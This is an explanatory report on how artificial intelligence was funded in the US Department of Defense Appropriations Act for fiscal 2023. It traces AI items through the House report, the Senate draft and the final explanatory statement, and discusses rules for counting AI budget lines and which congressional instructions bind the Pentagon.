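# Artificial intelligence in the fiscal year 2023 US defense appropriations act

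## How Congress funded the Pentagon for fiscal year 2023

The Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2023, funded nearly all of the Pentagon's military activities in the fiscal year from 1 October 2022 to 30 September 2023. Congress passed it in December 2022 as Division C of the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023 (Public Law 117-328), which combined all twelve of that year's regular spending bills. *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2023*, a Congressional Research Service (CRS) analysis (Towell and Keys, 2024), put the act's total at $788.5 billion. The act divides that money into accounts by what it buys, such as personnel, upkeep, equipment and research. Artificial intelligence has no account of its own, so money for it is in individual budget lines, the numbered entries in the funding tables beneath each account.

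### Authorization and appropriation

Congress normally passes two large defense laws a year, and news coverage often confuses them. An authorization sets policy and recommends amounts, while an appropriation lets an agency spend money. The authorization for fiscal 2023 was the National Defense Authorization Act, which President Biden signed on 23 December 2022, six days before he signed the appropriations. Its amounts did not bind the appropriators. For research and development, the authorizers approved $138.9 billion and the appropriators provided $139.8 billion. McGarry (2023), in *FY2023 National Defense Authorization Act*, notes that a statute requires Congress to authorize defense programs every year, but that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, sees no practical consequence if Congress appropriates money without doing so. An announcement that Congress "authorized"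 a sum for an AI program is therefore not evidence that the program received it.

### The House defense subcommittee

The House version of the funding bill starts in the House Appropriations Subcommittee on Defense (the House defense subcommittee). According to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Defense*, the subcommittee covers the military departments, the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the defense agencies, the military health system and the intelligence agencies. A different subcommittee handles military construction.

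Betty McCollum, a Minnesota Democrat, was chairing the subcommittee by 24 February 2021, when she opened a hearing (McCollum, 2021, *Chair McCollum Statement at Future Defense Spending Hearing*), and she led it through the rest of the 117th Congress. Ken Calvert, a California Republican, was the ranking member, the senior member of the minority. For the 2023 bill, they received more than 10,000 requests from colleagues for programs, projects and report language and met 73% of them at least in part, which is one reason the final tables contain so many small, very specific items.

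McCollum lost the subcommittee chair because Republicans won a House majority in the November 2022 elections, and the majority party holds every committee chair. The new Congress convened on 3 January 2023, five days after Biden signed the act. Calvert took over, and a 2023 hearing record of the House Appropriations Committee lists him as chairman. The Washington Examiner described the move as expected given his previous post. McCollum stayed on as the subcommittee's top Democrat, her office announced in *McCollum Named to Appropriations Committee for the 118th Congress* (2023).

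Congresswoman Betty McCollum gave her fullest public account of the bill in her opening statement to the full Appropriations Committee on 22 June 2022, printed in *Appropriations Committee Approves Fiscal Year 2023 Defense Funding Bill* (Office of Congresswoman Betty McCollum, 2022). She did not mention artificial intelligence. In her only remark on advanced technology, she cited Russia's poor performance early in its invasion of Ukraine and argued that "it does us no good to invest in high tech weapons" if the military cannot get the right equipment to its troops, and that new platforms work only if the services can maintain them over the long term. She also said she had made 624 cuts to the request, the largest $90 million and the smallest $32,000.

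Her silence on AI means little, because the committee took its positions on AI in its report and tables, which are usually more detailed than speeches and press summaries. The account-by-account summary in House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Appropriations Committee Releases Fiscal Year 2023 Defense Funding Bill* (2022) also names no AI item, though it lists $4.06 billion for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and $11.2 billion for cyberspace activities.

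### From June to December 2022

The administration sent its request to Congress on 28 March 2022 and revised it on 7 June. The House defense subcommittee approved its bill by voice vote on 15 June, after 18 hearings, some of them classified. On 22 June, the full Appropriations Committee approved the bill, H.R. 8236, by 32 votes to 26. Apart from McCollum's package of technical changes, the amendments the committee adopted did not concern military technology. Two would have repealed the 2001 and 2002 authorizations for the use of military force, for example, and one barred money for the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The House never voted on the bill.

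On 28 July, Senator Jon Tester, the Montana Democrat who chaired the Senate's defense subcommittee, introduced S. 4663, and the Senate committee posted the chairman's mark on its website the same day. (A mark is a committee's or chair's proposed version of a bill, with its own funding levels.) Neither the full committee nor the Senate acted on the bill, so the text people call "the Senate version" is a draft that senators never voted on.

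The fiscal year began on 1 October without a defense bill, and Congress kept the government running on stopgap funding. In a floor speech, *Funding the U.S. Government*, outgoing House majority leader Hoyer (2022) complained that the House had passed six of the twelve spending bills while the Senate had passed none by the deadline, and that senators had become "enamored with doing an omnibus at the last second". Negotiators from both parties and both chambers settled the defense bill and the other eleven in an omnibus, a single package of many spending bills, which Senator Patrick Leahy, chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, introduced late on 19 December. The Senate passed it 68 to 29 on 22 December, and the House passed it 225 to 201 the next day, with one member voting present. Biden signed it on 29 December.

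When the two chambers pass different bills, a conference committee normally reconciles them and publishes a joint statement explaining the deal. In 2022 there was no conference. The negotiators instead amended an unrelated bill, H.R. 2617, to include their text, and Leahy placed an explanatory statement in the *Congressional Record* of 20 December. Section 4 of the act gives that statement the same effect on the allocation of funds as a conference committee's joint statement.

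The explanatory statement is the most important document for tracing AI money because it divides each account among programs and contains instructions for the Pentagon. *Explanatory Statement Submitted by Mr. Leahy* (Leahy, 2022) opens its defense division on page S8029 of the *Record*. There it says that the language of the House committee's June report, House Report 117-388, carries the same weight as the statement itself unless the statement specifically says otherwise. A House instruction about AI could therefore bind the Pentagon even if the final text never repeated it. The passage does not give the July Senate draft the same standing. The plain-text edition of the *Record* omits many of the funding tables, which the Government Publishing Office stored as images, so a keyword search there will miss much of the funding information.

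### The totals, and why they disagree

Towell and Keys give the following figures for the four largest groups of accounts and for the whole act. The total also includes smaller items, such as the defense health program.

| Billions of dollars | Fiscal 2022 enacted | Fiscal 2023 request | House bill (June) | Senate draft (July) | Final act (December) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel | 157.5 | 164.1 | 163.3 | 163.0 | 163.0 |
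| Operation and maintenance | 256.3 | 270.2 | 269.4 | 275.7 | 278.1 |
| Procurement | 144.9 | 144.9 | 143.9 | 156.7 | 162.2 |
| Research and development | 119.2 | 130.1 | 131.7 | 134.6 | 139.8 |
| **Total** | **719.6** | **752.4** | **752.4** | **782.8** | **788.5** |

Congress gave the Pentagon $36.0 billion (4.8%) more than the administration requested and $68.9 billion more than the year before. About three quarters of the money above the request went to procurement and to research and development, and the final figure for each was higher than in either chamber's draft. Towell and Keys count $8.0 billion that Congress added for rising prices, including $3.7 billion for fuel.

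Senate documents show a research request of $129.9 billion, rather than the $130.1 billion in the request column, because of the June revision and because the two chambers file some programs under different titles. Calculated increases "above the request" can therefore differ slightly depending on which chamber's figures are used.

*Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023 Summary of Appropriations Provisions by Subcommittee*, a press summary posted by the Office of Rep. Houlahan, gives the defense act $797.7 billion in discretionary spending, $9.2 billion more than CRS does. Almost all of the difference is in military personnel, for which Leahy lists $172.7 billion and Towell and Keys list $163.0 billion. The CRS figures leave out accrual payments for TRICARE for Life, a health program for older military retirees. Congressional scorekeepers count these payments as discretionary, although the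 payments arise from other statutes.

That accounts for $9.7 billion, which is half a billion too much. The extra half billion is probably mandatory spending, because the CRS total includes the CIA's retirement fund, which a strictly discretionary total would exclude. The previous year's House bill had a similar gap: House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Appropriations Subcommittee Approves Fiscal Year 2022 Defense Funding Bill* (2021) gives $705.9 billion without mandatory funding and $706.5 billion with it.

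The same difference in accounting explains why McCollum spoke of a $762 billion bill where CRS shows $752.4 billion. Her side's releases also differ on the increase over 2022. The 14 June release gives $33.207 billion, while the next day's, which Vote Smart reproduces as *Appropriations Subcommittee Approves Fiscal Year 2023 Defense Funding Bill* (2022), gives $32.207 billion. The first figure fits the 2022 base that the December summary implies, so the second looks like a typing error. The $858 billion that Leahy (2022) announced for defense in *Omnibus* is a broader sum that also includes military construction and the Energy Department's nuclear weapons work.

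None of this affects the AI items, which are outside the personnel accounts, but it does affect AI spending as a share of the total. The CRS totals are the better base for calculating that share because CRS treats 2022 and 2023 the same way.

### Accounts, budget lines and program increases

Three groups of accounts can fund AI. Operation and maintenance pays for running the existing force, including training, repairs, spare parts, bases, and a good deal of software and contracted services. Procurement pays for finished equipment such as aircraft, ships and vehicles. Research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E) covers work from basic science at universities to prototype testing, and contains most of the identifiable AI items.

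The period in which the Pentagon may commit money to a contract or other obligation also depends on the kind of money. Operation and maintenance money and military personnel money generally last one year, RDT&E money two years, and procurement money three, or five for shipbuilding. The Pentagon could therefore make new commitments for a research item in the 2023 act until 30 September 2024, and could make the payments later still. Towell and Keys found that appropriators justified some cuts by citing "historic unobligated balances", meaning that the programs had repeatedly reached the end of the period with money left over.

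For procurement and RDT&E, Leahy defines a budget line, legally a "program, project, and activity", as the most specific level of budget item in the act, the committee reports, the classified annexes and the Pentagon's P-1 and R-1 documents, which list procurement and research lines respectively. For operation and maintenance, the term refers to the whole account. An AI project in RDT&E may therefore have its own line, or at least a visible adjustment within one, whereas a similar project in operation and maintenance can be hidden in an account worth tens of billions of dollars.

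Congress changes the request line by line. A program increase is money it adds above the request, which the Pentagon may spend only on the purpose named in the table. Towell and Keys counted nearly 600 such additions in the main RDT&E accounts, totaling $6.6 billion, or about $11 million each. The Pentagon must award this money competitively or give it to programs that have won competitions before. The exception is community project funding, the current name for earmarks, which goes to a recipient Congress has chosen. RDT&E included only $54.2 million of it.

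Congress made just as many cuts as increases. Outside military personnel, it made more than 650 small reductions worth $9.9 billion, citing unjustified or excess growth in over 200 of them. A budget line can receive both a cut and an increase in the same year, and neither is visible in the net figure. Towell and Keys point out that Congress may use dozens of different phrases for its adjustments, so a search for "program increase" alone will miss some.

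### The Pentagon's new AI office

The Pentagon reorganized its central AI work before this budget reached Congress. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks created the post of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) in a memo of 8 December 2021, and the officer's organization, also abbreviated CDAO, opened on 1 February 2022. The Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), a second memo dated that day, sets out the office's powers.

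The CDAO brought together four existing organizations. It replaced the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, until then the Pentagon's main AI office, and inherited its authority to sign contracts. It also took charge of the Defense Digital Service, a team that builds and repairs software, and Advana, a data and analytics platform developed in the comptroller's office. The fourth organization, the office of the Chief Data Officer, was not fully merged because a 2019 law required that officer to report through the Pentagon's chief information officer. Hicks could only align the post with the CDAO and ask for a draft bill to change the rule. The chief information officer, John Sherman, ran the CDAO in an acting capacity until Craig Martell, a machine learning specialist from the technology industry, arrived in June 2022.

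Hicks gave the office the coordinating job of leading strategy and policy, building shared digital infrastructure, and scaling up proven tools, while the military services and agencies kept developing their own AI. Martell (2023), in *Statement for the Record*, told a House Armed Services subcommittee that improving data quality was the office's top priority, and described its contribution to AI development as "scaffolding": data labeling, model catalogs and testing tools that any developer in government or industry could use. The CDAO's own budget is therefore only part of what the Pentagon spent on AI. The office was less than eight weeks old and had no permanent head when the 2023 request went to Congress, so a search of that year's budget papers should include the names of the organizations it absorbed.

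## Comparing the request, the House bill and the Senate draft

### What the Pentagon asked for

Any comparison must begin with the request, which is the hardest of the three versions to total for AI. It has no AI account, so anyone who wants a total must first decide which budget lines count as AI.

Officials described parts of the request to a House Armed Services subcommittee on 18 May 2022. The committee's transcript is titled *Department of Defense Information Technology, Digital Developments, and Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The subcommittee works on the authorization, not the appropriation, but its witnesses included John Sherman, then the CDAO's acting head, and Margie Palmieri, its principal deputy. Palmieri told members that much of the office's budget for fiscal 2022 and 2023 was for shared foundations: a computing platform, software tools, and data policies that would give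 staff access to data from across the department.

The office was also putting people and money into Deputy Secretary Hicks's AI and Data Accelerator initiative, which mainly served the combatant commands, the headquarters that oversee US military operations. The plan was to send data teams to all 11 commands, along with "flyaway teams" of technical experts, according to DefenseScoop's *Senate appropriations bill would double-down on tactical AI for combatant commands*. Palmieri said the teams would bring the commands two existing products, the Advana analytics platform and Project Maven, an AI program that began by analyzing drone video.

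Neither official gave a dollar figure for AI in the oral testimony. Sherman's other office, that of the chief information officer, kept responsibility for cloud computing, networks and cybersecurity. He told members that the new cloud contract was important to the CDAO's work. Depending on how broadly AI spending is defined, a total might include part of that contract or only the CDAO's own budget.

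A strict count would miss a good deal of AI spending. The CDAO had inherited five contracting arrangements from the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and Palmieri explained that other organizations in the department could use them, for example to hire data labelers or arrange tests of an AI system. A command that did so would presumably pay from its own funds, so the purchase would appear in its own budget.

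James Langevin, who chaired the subcommittee, recalled that its members had been frustrated a year earlier by the lack of transparency in the information technology request. He credited Sherman with a "remarkable transformation" since then.

The request for an individual budget line is a safer baseline than any AI total. The Pentagon's R-1 document lists the amount requested for each research program, and the committees print that amount beside their own figure, so a reader can see what each committee changed.

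### AI in the House report

McCollum filed House Report 117-388, the House Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2023* (2022), on 24 June 2022. It is more than 450 pages long, but only one heading in its table of contents includes "artificial intelligence". The passage under that heading, "Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy for Data Analytics and Sensor Systems", is on page 234, at the end of the chapter on Space Force research. A passage on autonomy, "Resilient Autonomous Systems Research and Workforce Diversity", is on page 207 with the Navy's research programs.

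The House committee put both passages under a single service's research account, and no heading in the contents mentions the CDAO or the organizations it absorbed. The committee's list of major research initiatives includes hypersonic weapons, the B-21 bomber, missile-warning satellites and DARPA's budget as a whole, but not AI. The committee seems to have treated AI more as a feature of particular programs than as a program of its own, at least in the parts of the report it chose to highlight.

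A search for AI projects can start with the headings, but a project can also appear as a few words in a funding table. As in the *Congressional Record*, many tables in the plain-text edition of the House report are images. The detailed research tables begin on page 375, and a careful researcher has to read them by eye.

The committee's longest complaint about digital matters, "Cyber Activities" on page 8, is that it could not tell which Pentagon offices were responsible for cyber policy and operations. At a "quick glance", it found two deputy-level cyber posts under the policy chief and three senior cybersecurity posts in the chief information officer's office. The Pentagon also had a cybersecurity branch at the Defense Information Systems Agency, US Cyber Command, the Defense Cyber Crime Center and a separate cyber establishment in each military service.

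The committee therefore directed the Secretary of Defense to report within 90 days of the act becoming law, or by 29 March 2023. The report had to include an organizational chart, explain the differences among the "surfeit of cyber positions", and identify who handled cyber education, scholarships and recruitment.

This passage provides no money and does not mention AI, but it is relevant because the CDAO had a similar problem. At the May hearing, Langevin first asked how the new office would divide its duties with the chief information officer. Palmieri replied that her staff were reviewing more than 40 foundational documents that assigned roles to the older organizations. They had also found about 21 working groups with some oversight of the CDAO's subjects and had begun to close some of them.

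The committee "directs" the Secretary to act on cyber by a set date, but in the microelectronics passage just above, it "encourages" the Secretary to continue work already under way. The first verb signals an instruction, while the second leaves the decision to officials.

The minority views begin on page 458, after the record of the full committee's votes. They are the opinions of the members who signed them, not of the committee, so an objection there is evidence of a political dispute and not an instruction to the Pentagon.

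### AI in the Senate draft

Tester's draft of 28 July came with a short press summary and a much longer explanatory statement. The two give different impressions of its AI funding.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's press summary, *Summary Subcommittee on Defense Fiscal Year 2023 Appropriations Bill* (2022), lists $277 million for "various cyber and artificial intelligence initiatives". The money was meant to continue carrying out recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), whose 2021 final report had called for large increases in AI spending. The summary also lists $1.8 billion to modernize test and evaluation infrastructure for emerging technologies, including AI.

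The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2023* recommends $200 million on top of the request to improve AI at the combatant commands, in a section headed "Tactical Artificial Intelligence". Congress had provided the same amount for fiscal 2022. The statement credits that money with "notable improvements" in the commands' ability to use data for faster decisions, but gives no measurements to support this. It also calls for more investment in digital talent, meaning people with the skills to make modern data practices routine.

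The Pentagon could not spend the $200 million until 30 days after its comptroller had sent Congress a plan with the proposed activities and the expected dates for committing the money. The plan also had to explain how the new work built on the previous year's, and how the Pentagon would pay for any work it meant to continue. Senators were proposing for the second year in a row to add money for an activity that the Pentagon called a high priority, and the drafters wrote that they expected future budget requests to include funds for it.

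Neither document supports adding the $200 million to the $277 million to get a total of $477 million for AI. The statement's list of the committee's main initiatives includes the $200 million but not the $277 million, and the press summary does the reverse. The smaller amount could be part of the larger one, or the two could be separate.

The statement gives a fuller account of the test money. The exact figure is $1.805 billion, spread over the Navy's research account, the defense-wide research account and the account for operational testing. The money was only for upgrades to laboratories and test ranges in eight areas:

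- the electromagnetic spectrum
- hypersonics
- directed energy, such as lasers
- space
- targets
- data management
- AI and autonomous systems
- a test and evaluation "innovation hub"

For fiscal 2022, Congress had added $798 million for similar upgrades, which according to the statement focused on only the first five areas. Data management and AI were therefore new to the list, which suggests that senators had begun to see AI testing as a physical infrastructure problem that requires ranges and equipment as well as software. The statement does not divide the $1.805 billion among the eight areas, but it would have required the Pentagon's testing officials to send Congress a spending plan for each project, which would have shown the committees how much was planned for AI.

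A smaller data item, $50 million for pilot projects to integrate data on munitions and fuel, is easy to miss because it appears under the defense industrial base.

### Following the Senate's sums to the final act

On 19 December, the Senate Appropriations Committee summarized the negotiated bill in *Summary Subcommittee on Defense Fiscal Year 2023 Appropriations Bill* (2022), which has the same title as its July summary. Three of the amounts in the July summary clearly correspond to later amounts in the December one.

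| Purpose | Senate draft (July) | Final act (December) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber and AI initiatives following the NSCAI | $277 million | $430.4 million | +55% |
| Test infrastructure for emerging technologies, including AI | $1.805 billion | $1.1 billion | −39% |
| Data pilots for munitions and fuel | $50 million | $20 million | −60% |

The $430.4 million is the figure most likely to appear in accounts of what the act did for AI, but neither summary separates AI from cyber, names the initiatives or identifies the NSCAI recommendations that the money was supposed to carry out. If most of the $153.4 million increase between July and December went to network security, the AI portion may hardly have changed. It is also not quite certain that the whole sum is new money, because the committee introduced the list as "increases" but some entries are totals, such as $22.4 billion for science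 and technology research, of which only $5.9 billion is an increase.

The committee had been more specific nine months earlier. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Summary Subcommittee on Defense Fiscal Year 2022 Appropriations Bill* (2022) lists $200 million for AI at the combatant commands and $50 million for recruiting and developing AI talent, separately from $62 million to protect networks and $23 million for training at Cyber Command. Only one item, $70 million for DARPA, combines AI with cyber and data analytics.

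Those five items total $405 million, close to the $430.4 million for fiscal 2023, but the similarity may be a coincidence. The committee gave the 2022 items as examples, not a complete list, and did not connect them to the NSCAI. Still, the older summary shows that a breakdown was possible. Getting one for 2023 requires going through the final tables line by line.

Funding for testing fell by about $700 million from the Senate draft but was still well above the previous year's $798 million. The committee's summary for 2022 lists that year's increase as more than $850 million, perhaps because it includes more projects. The December summary repeats most of the July list of technologies, including AI, but gives no amount for any of them. The negotiators may have cut each area in proportion or dropped some projects. AI is one of seven technologies that share the $1.1 billion, so it would be wrong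 to cite the whole amount as AI spending.

The December summary omits tactical AI. This is only weak evidence that the negotiators dropped it, because the July summary also omitted it even though the $200 million was certainly in the draft.

### The research totals

Total RDT&E funding was $131.7 billion in the House bill, $134.6 billion in the Senate draft and $139.8 billion in the final act. The lower House figure is poor evidence that the House cared less about technology, because the two committees worked under very different spending limits. The House Appropriations Committee kept its $761.7 billion bill within $2.9 million of the request, so it could add $1.56 billion for research only by cutting elsewhere. It took $803 million from military personnel, $848 million from operation and maintenance and $967 million from procurement. The Senate Appropriations Committee had $30.4 billion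 more than the request to spend, and its draft raised research by $4.77 billion.

The Senate figure also excludes $1.5 billion that Section 8121 of the draft bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2022), set aside for rising prices. The Pentagon could transfer this money to either procurement or research.

The negotiators settled on an amount $6.7 billion above the midpoint between the House and Senate figures, which was about $133.1 billion. They could do so because the whole bill had grown. Towell and Keys show a final total $5.7 billion above the Senate draft and $36.1 billion above the House bill. The final amount for an individual AI program can also fall outside the range between the two chambers' figures, as happened with the NSCAI and test-range sums, which differed from the Senate draft in opposite directions.

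The totals are too large to show much about AI. Even if all of the $430.4 million had been for AI research, it would have made up 0.3% of the final RDT&E total. Ordinary adjustments to a few aircraft and satellite programs would hide an increase or cut of that size.

### Whose instructions survived

The final tables replaced all earlier funding amounts, including those in the House report and the Senate draft. The House report's instructions still apply, however, because Leahy's December statement gives them the same weight as its own language unless the statement says otherwise.

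The House wording from June stands unless the December statement contradicts it. This rule applies to the instruction for a cyber report due on 29 March 2023, the Space Force passage on AI and the Navy passage on autonomous systems. Someone who searched only the December text for "artificial intelligence" could miss all three. The rule gave McCollum's committee an advantage it would not otherwise have had, since its bill never reached a vote in the House.

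The Senate draft had no such protection. The U.S. Senate had referred the bill, *S. 4663* (2022), to its Appropriations Committee, which never voted on it. The version on the committee's website is marked as a draft for members and staff "in preparation for markup", the meeting at which a committee amends and approves a bill. The report number is still a placeholder, "117–000". The accompanying statement uses the phrase "the Committee recommends" throughout, although the full committee had made no recommendations.

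A Senate instruction bound the Pentagon only if the negotiators wrote it into the December statement or the act itself. The ban on new software pilots in section 8107 of the draft and the spending plan for test ranges both need to be checked against those documents. For tactical AI, the open questions are whether the final tables include the $200 million and whether the December statement repeats the requirement for a plan before the Pentagon could spend it.

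## Adding up the AI money in the final tables

Leahy's explanatory statement has no subtotal for AI, so anyone who wants one has to add up the individual items. The rule for which items count is best set first, to avoid the temptation to choose items that make the total impressive.

### A rule for counting

Under a strict rule, a budget line or program increase counts as AI only if its printed label contains "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "machine learning". Autonomy items go on a second list and general data and software items on a third, because their short labels rarely give enough detail to tell whether the work is AI. Some of it is by any sensible definition, but an unmanned boat may steer by fairly simple programmed rules, and a data platform may do little more than keep maintenance records in order.

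The total includes the whole final amount of any line with AI in its title. For other lines, it includes only increases labeled as AI, because the rest of the line pays for other things. An AI increase inside an AI-titled line is already part of that line's final amount, so adding it separately would count the money twice.

### The Army table

The Army's RDT&E table has three lines for AI and machine learning, one each in basic research, applied research and advanced technology development. Congress gave them $10.456 million, $16.454 million and $6.395 million, the amounts the Pentagon had requested. Together they come to $33.3 million.

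Another eleven program increases, which add about $94 million, have AI or machine learning in their labels. They fall under various lines with other titles, so none of this money is counted twice.

| Army research items | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Three dedicated AI lines | 33.3 |
| Increase for lightweight vehicle structures | 19.0 |
| Increase for "pragmatic AI" | 15.0 |
| Increase for countering hostile AI | 12.5 |
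| Eight other increases | about 47.5 |
| **Total** | **about 127** |

The act gave the Army roughly $17 billion for research, and the items in the table make up about 0.75 percent of that. Searching only for lines with AI in the title would turn up $33 million and miss the other $94 million.

Congress left the Army's three dedicated AI lines alone, even though it added money to early-stage research in general. The American Institute of Physics reports that Pentagon funding for the three early stages of research rose 18% to $22.3 billion, although the administration had asked for a 13% cut.

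The eleven increases are also small compared with that year's additions overall. They average about $8.5 million, compared with about $11 million for the nearly 600 research increases that Towell and Keys counted, and they make up about 1.4% of the money in that larger group. The three largest items account for half of the $94 million, and the other eight average about $6 million, which is enough to fund a research project but not to equip a force.

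This pattern suggests that Congress funded AI in the Army mostly through separate projects that individual members wanted, rather than through a plan to expand the Army's own AI research. The labels alone don't prove this, because the Army may have welcomed some of the additions or asked for them informally.

### The other research accounts

The Army received only about an eighth of the research money. The Department of Defense's R-1 for fiscal 2024 lists what Congress enacted for 2023, which provides a check on the final tables. It shows $34.5 billion for Defense-Wide research, $16.6 billion for the Space Force and $446 million for operational testing. The Army, Navy and Air Force shared the remaining $88.1 billion.

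If AI labels were as common in the other accounts as in the Army's, the strict count for all research would be about $1.0 billion. That figure is only an illustration, because there is no good reason to expect the accounts to be alike. The Defense-Wide account pays for DARPA and other central organizations, and one large item there could exceed the entire Army count. For example, the Senate draft proposed $200 million for AI at the combatant commands, more than one and a half times the Army count.

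The strict rule also works less well in the Defense-Wide table, where many titles refer to an organization or a field of research. A line titled for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would count in full, including any money for ordinary data management. DARPA funds much of its AI research under broad headings such as information and communications technology, which would not count. The rule would also exclude the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, and joint command and control, the effort to connect the services' sensors and weapons, because AI is not in their names, even though it is important to both.

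The rule can miss programs such as Project Maven, one of the Pentagon's best-known AI programs. The Pentagon set it up as the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, and a budget line under that title contains none of the three search terms. A careful count of the Defense-Wide table therefore needs a second list of known AI programs and organizations, with the request and final amount for each. This list should be separate from the strict total so that readers can see how much depends on the counter's own knowledge.

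A complete list of the CDAO's research lines would still show only part of its budget, because salaries, software subscriptions and contracted services usually come from operation and maintenance funding.

### Money outside research

Four items outside the research accounts are close enough to AI to appear in some totals. Only one of them has AI in its description.

| Item | Millions of dollars | Where it belongs |
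|---|---|---|
| Commercial unmanned vessels and AI tools (Navy) | 20 | AI and autonomy, mixed |
| Special Operations Command's use of Advana | 8 | Data |
| Access to digital talent | 50 | Data and software |
| Fast fielding of innovative technologies | 150 | General technology |

The Navy's $20 million item covers both boats and software and does not divide the money between them. A strict count can include the full amount with a note or leave it out, but any split would be a guess. Special Operations Command, which oversees the military's commando forces, got its $8 million for the Advana platform, which the CDAO had taken over. That money paid for wider use of a CDAO product but would not appear in the CDAO's own budget.

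The $150 million is by far the largest item and the least clearly AI-related. It went to Accelerate the Procurement and Fielding of Innovative Technologies (APFIT), a program that helps companies move fully developed products into production and military use. The program is open to many kinds of technology, and the appropriation doesn't set a share for AI. The amount spent on AI therefore depends on which products the Pentagon selects, and can be determined only from the list of awards.

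Adding the Navy item to the Army count gives about $147 million. Adding the other three items, none of which has AI in its label, gives about $355 million, nearly two and a half times as much. Published totals can differ this much even when everyone has read the tables correctly.

Some research money is also outside the RDT&E accounts. The Department of Defense's R-1 lists $4.0 billion of this money for fiscal 2023, including $3.0 billion in the Defense Health Program. That program could fund a project to develop AI that reads medical scans, and a search of the main research tables would miss it.

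### Errors in both directions

A count based on labels leaves out AI that is part of something larger. If an aircraft program pays for software that recognizes targets, the table shows that money only as part of the aircraft's budget line. The Pentagon's budget justification books, which describe the projects within each research line, sometimes mention such work but often do not give a separate amount for it.

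This omission makes Congress look more important than it was. The table includes a short description of the purpose when Congress adds money, but nothing about AI that the Pentagon requested as part of a larger program. Congressional increases make up nearly three quarters of the Army count, but their true share is probably lower, because the count includes most of Congress's AI items and only the most obvious of the Pentagon's.

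Loose labels cause the opposite error, overcounting. The largest Army increase, $19 million, is for lightweight vehicle structures. AI may help engineers design or test the structures, but much of the money could go to materials and manufacturing. The strict rule still counts all of it, because excluding items that seem insufficiently related to AI would replace the rule with case-by-case judgment. Without the $19 million, the Army total would fall by 15%.

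The classified annex is a larger gap. It divides up money for secret programs, including intelligence work, where AI has an obvious use in analyzing images and intercepted messages. The public tables give no basis for estimating how much of that money is for AI.

Even a perfect count would cover only the money in the defense appropriations act. The Pentagon can later move some of that money, within limits, and Congress can provide more in separate legislation. The fiscal 2024 R-1 lists another $455 million in supplemental research funding for 2023, including money for Ukraine, which raises the research total from $139.7 billion to $140.1 billion.

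### Whether AI funding was a record

The omnibus may well have provided "record" funding for AI, but the 2023 tables alone are not enough to show it. A summary by the Senate Appropriations Committee lists AI with hypersonic weapons, 5G and quantum computing as "disruptive technologies" that the act supports, in a sentence that gives no amount for any of them. The committee's $430.4 million for initiatives following the NSCAI does not settle the matter either, because it combines AI with cyber.

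A record dollar amount for AI would also have been easy to reach, because total research funding grew. Department of Defense figures show it rising 17%, from $119.5 billion in fiscal 2022 to $139.7 billion in fiscal 2023. AI's share of research funding could have fallen by about a seventh without reducing the dollars it received. The American Institute of Physics attributes the size of the increase in early-stage research funding to the overall boost in defense spending that Republicans negotiated, which had little to do with AI in particular.

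A proper test would apply the same rule to the final tables for several earlier years and allow for changes in wording, which can create apparent increases and cuts. In fiscal 2022, for example, the Senate committee listed $50 million for recruiting and developing AI talent. The 2023 item for digital talent is also $50 million, but its description does not mention AI. If the two items paid for the same effort, a strict count would wrongly show a $50 million cut.

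### An estimate for the whole government

One official total for AI comes from the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) program, which coordinates computing research across federal agencies. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 requires agencies to report this spending. GovWin, a market research service for government contractors, reported in *AI R&D in the FY 2023 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2022) that the fiscal 2023 request contained $1.8 billion for AI research and development, nearly 6% more than the request for 2022.

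The $1.8 billion covers the whole federal government, so it is not an estimate of Pentagon spending. Because it is a request, which NITRD published about three weeks before Congress passed the omnibus, it excludes everything Congress added, including the Army's eleven increases. It also covers only research and development, so it would leave out AI that the military buys as a finished product or a service.

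The growth rate is also an unreliable measure of the Pentagon's interest in AI. GovWin notes that the 2023 figures include new reporting of AI research by the Defense Department. The 6% increase is only about $100 million, and some or all of it could be existing research that the Pentagon had not previously reported as AI.

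## Checking the conditions on the money and what followed

### Which words bind the Pentagon

An AI item in the 2023 documents may be a legal requirement, a firm instruction or a suggestion, depending on where it appears and which verb introduces it.

The statute has the most force. Its conditions often begin with "none of the funds", and officials who spend money in violation of one break the law. LegiList's *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023*, a section-by-section summary, describes one from the agriculture part of the omnibus. Section 706 bars the Department of Agriculture from buying new information technology systems without approval from its chief information officer and a review board. That section doesn't apply to the Pentagon, because section 3 of the omnibus limits "this Act" to the division in which it appears. A keyword search of the whole law will therefore turn up conditions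 on digital spending that have nothing to do with defense.

Division C's account paragraphs provide lump sums, such as a single amount for all Army research, while the AI labels are in Leahy's tables. The general provisions, numbered from section 8001, are the place to check whether the statute itself names AI, because appropriators put conditions that apply across accounts there.

Some amounts in the tables are nearly as binding as statute. Section 8006 requires the Pentagon to follow the project tables as if they were part of the act wherever Congress provided more than the budget request. That covers the Army's eleven AI increases but not its three dedicated AI lines, which Congress funded at exactly the requested amounts, so the law protects the additions more firmly than the Army's own AI program.

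The instructions in the explanatory statement come below the tables. They typically say that the Secretary of Defense or another official "is directed to" do something. Section 4 of the omnibus treats the statement like one from a conference committee, which is not law either. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court held that an agency with a lump-sum appropriation is not legally bound by what committee reports say about how to spend it. The Court would not review the Indian Health Service's decision to close a program for disabled children that Congress had discussed in reports but never written into a statute.

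Pentagon officials still usually follow such instructions because the same committees write the next year's bill. "Encourages" is weaker than an instruction, and the equal-weight rule for House Report 117-388 does not make it an order.

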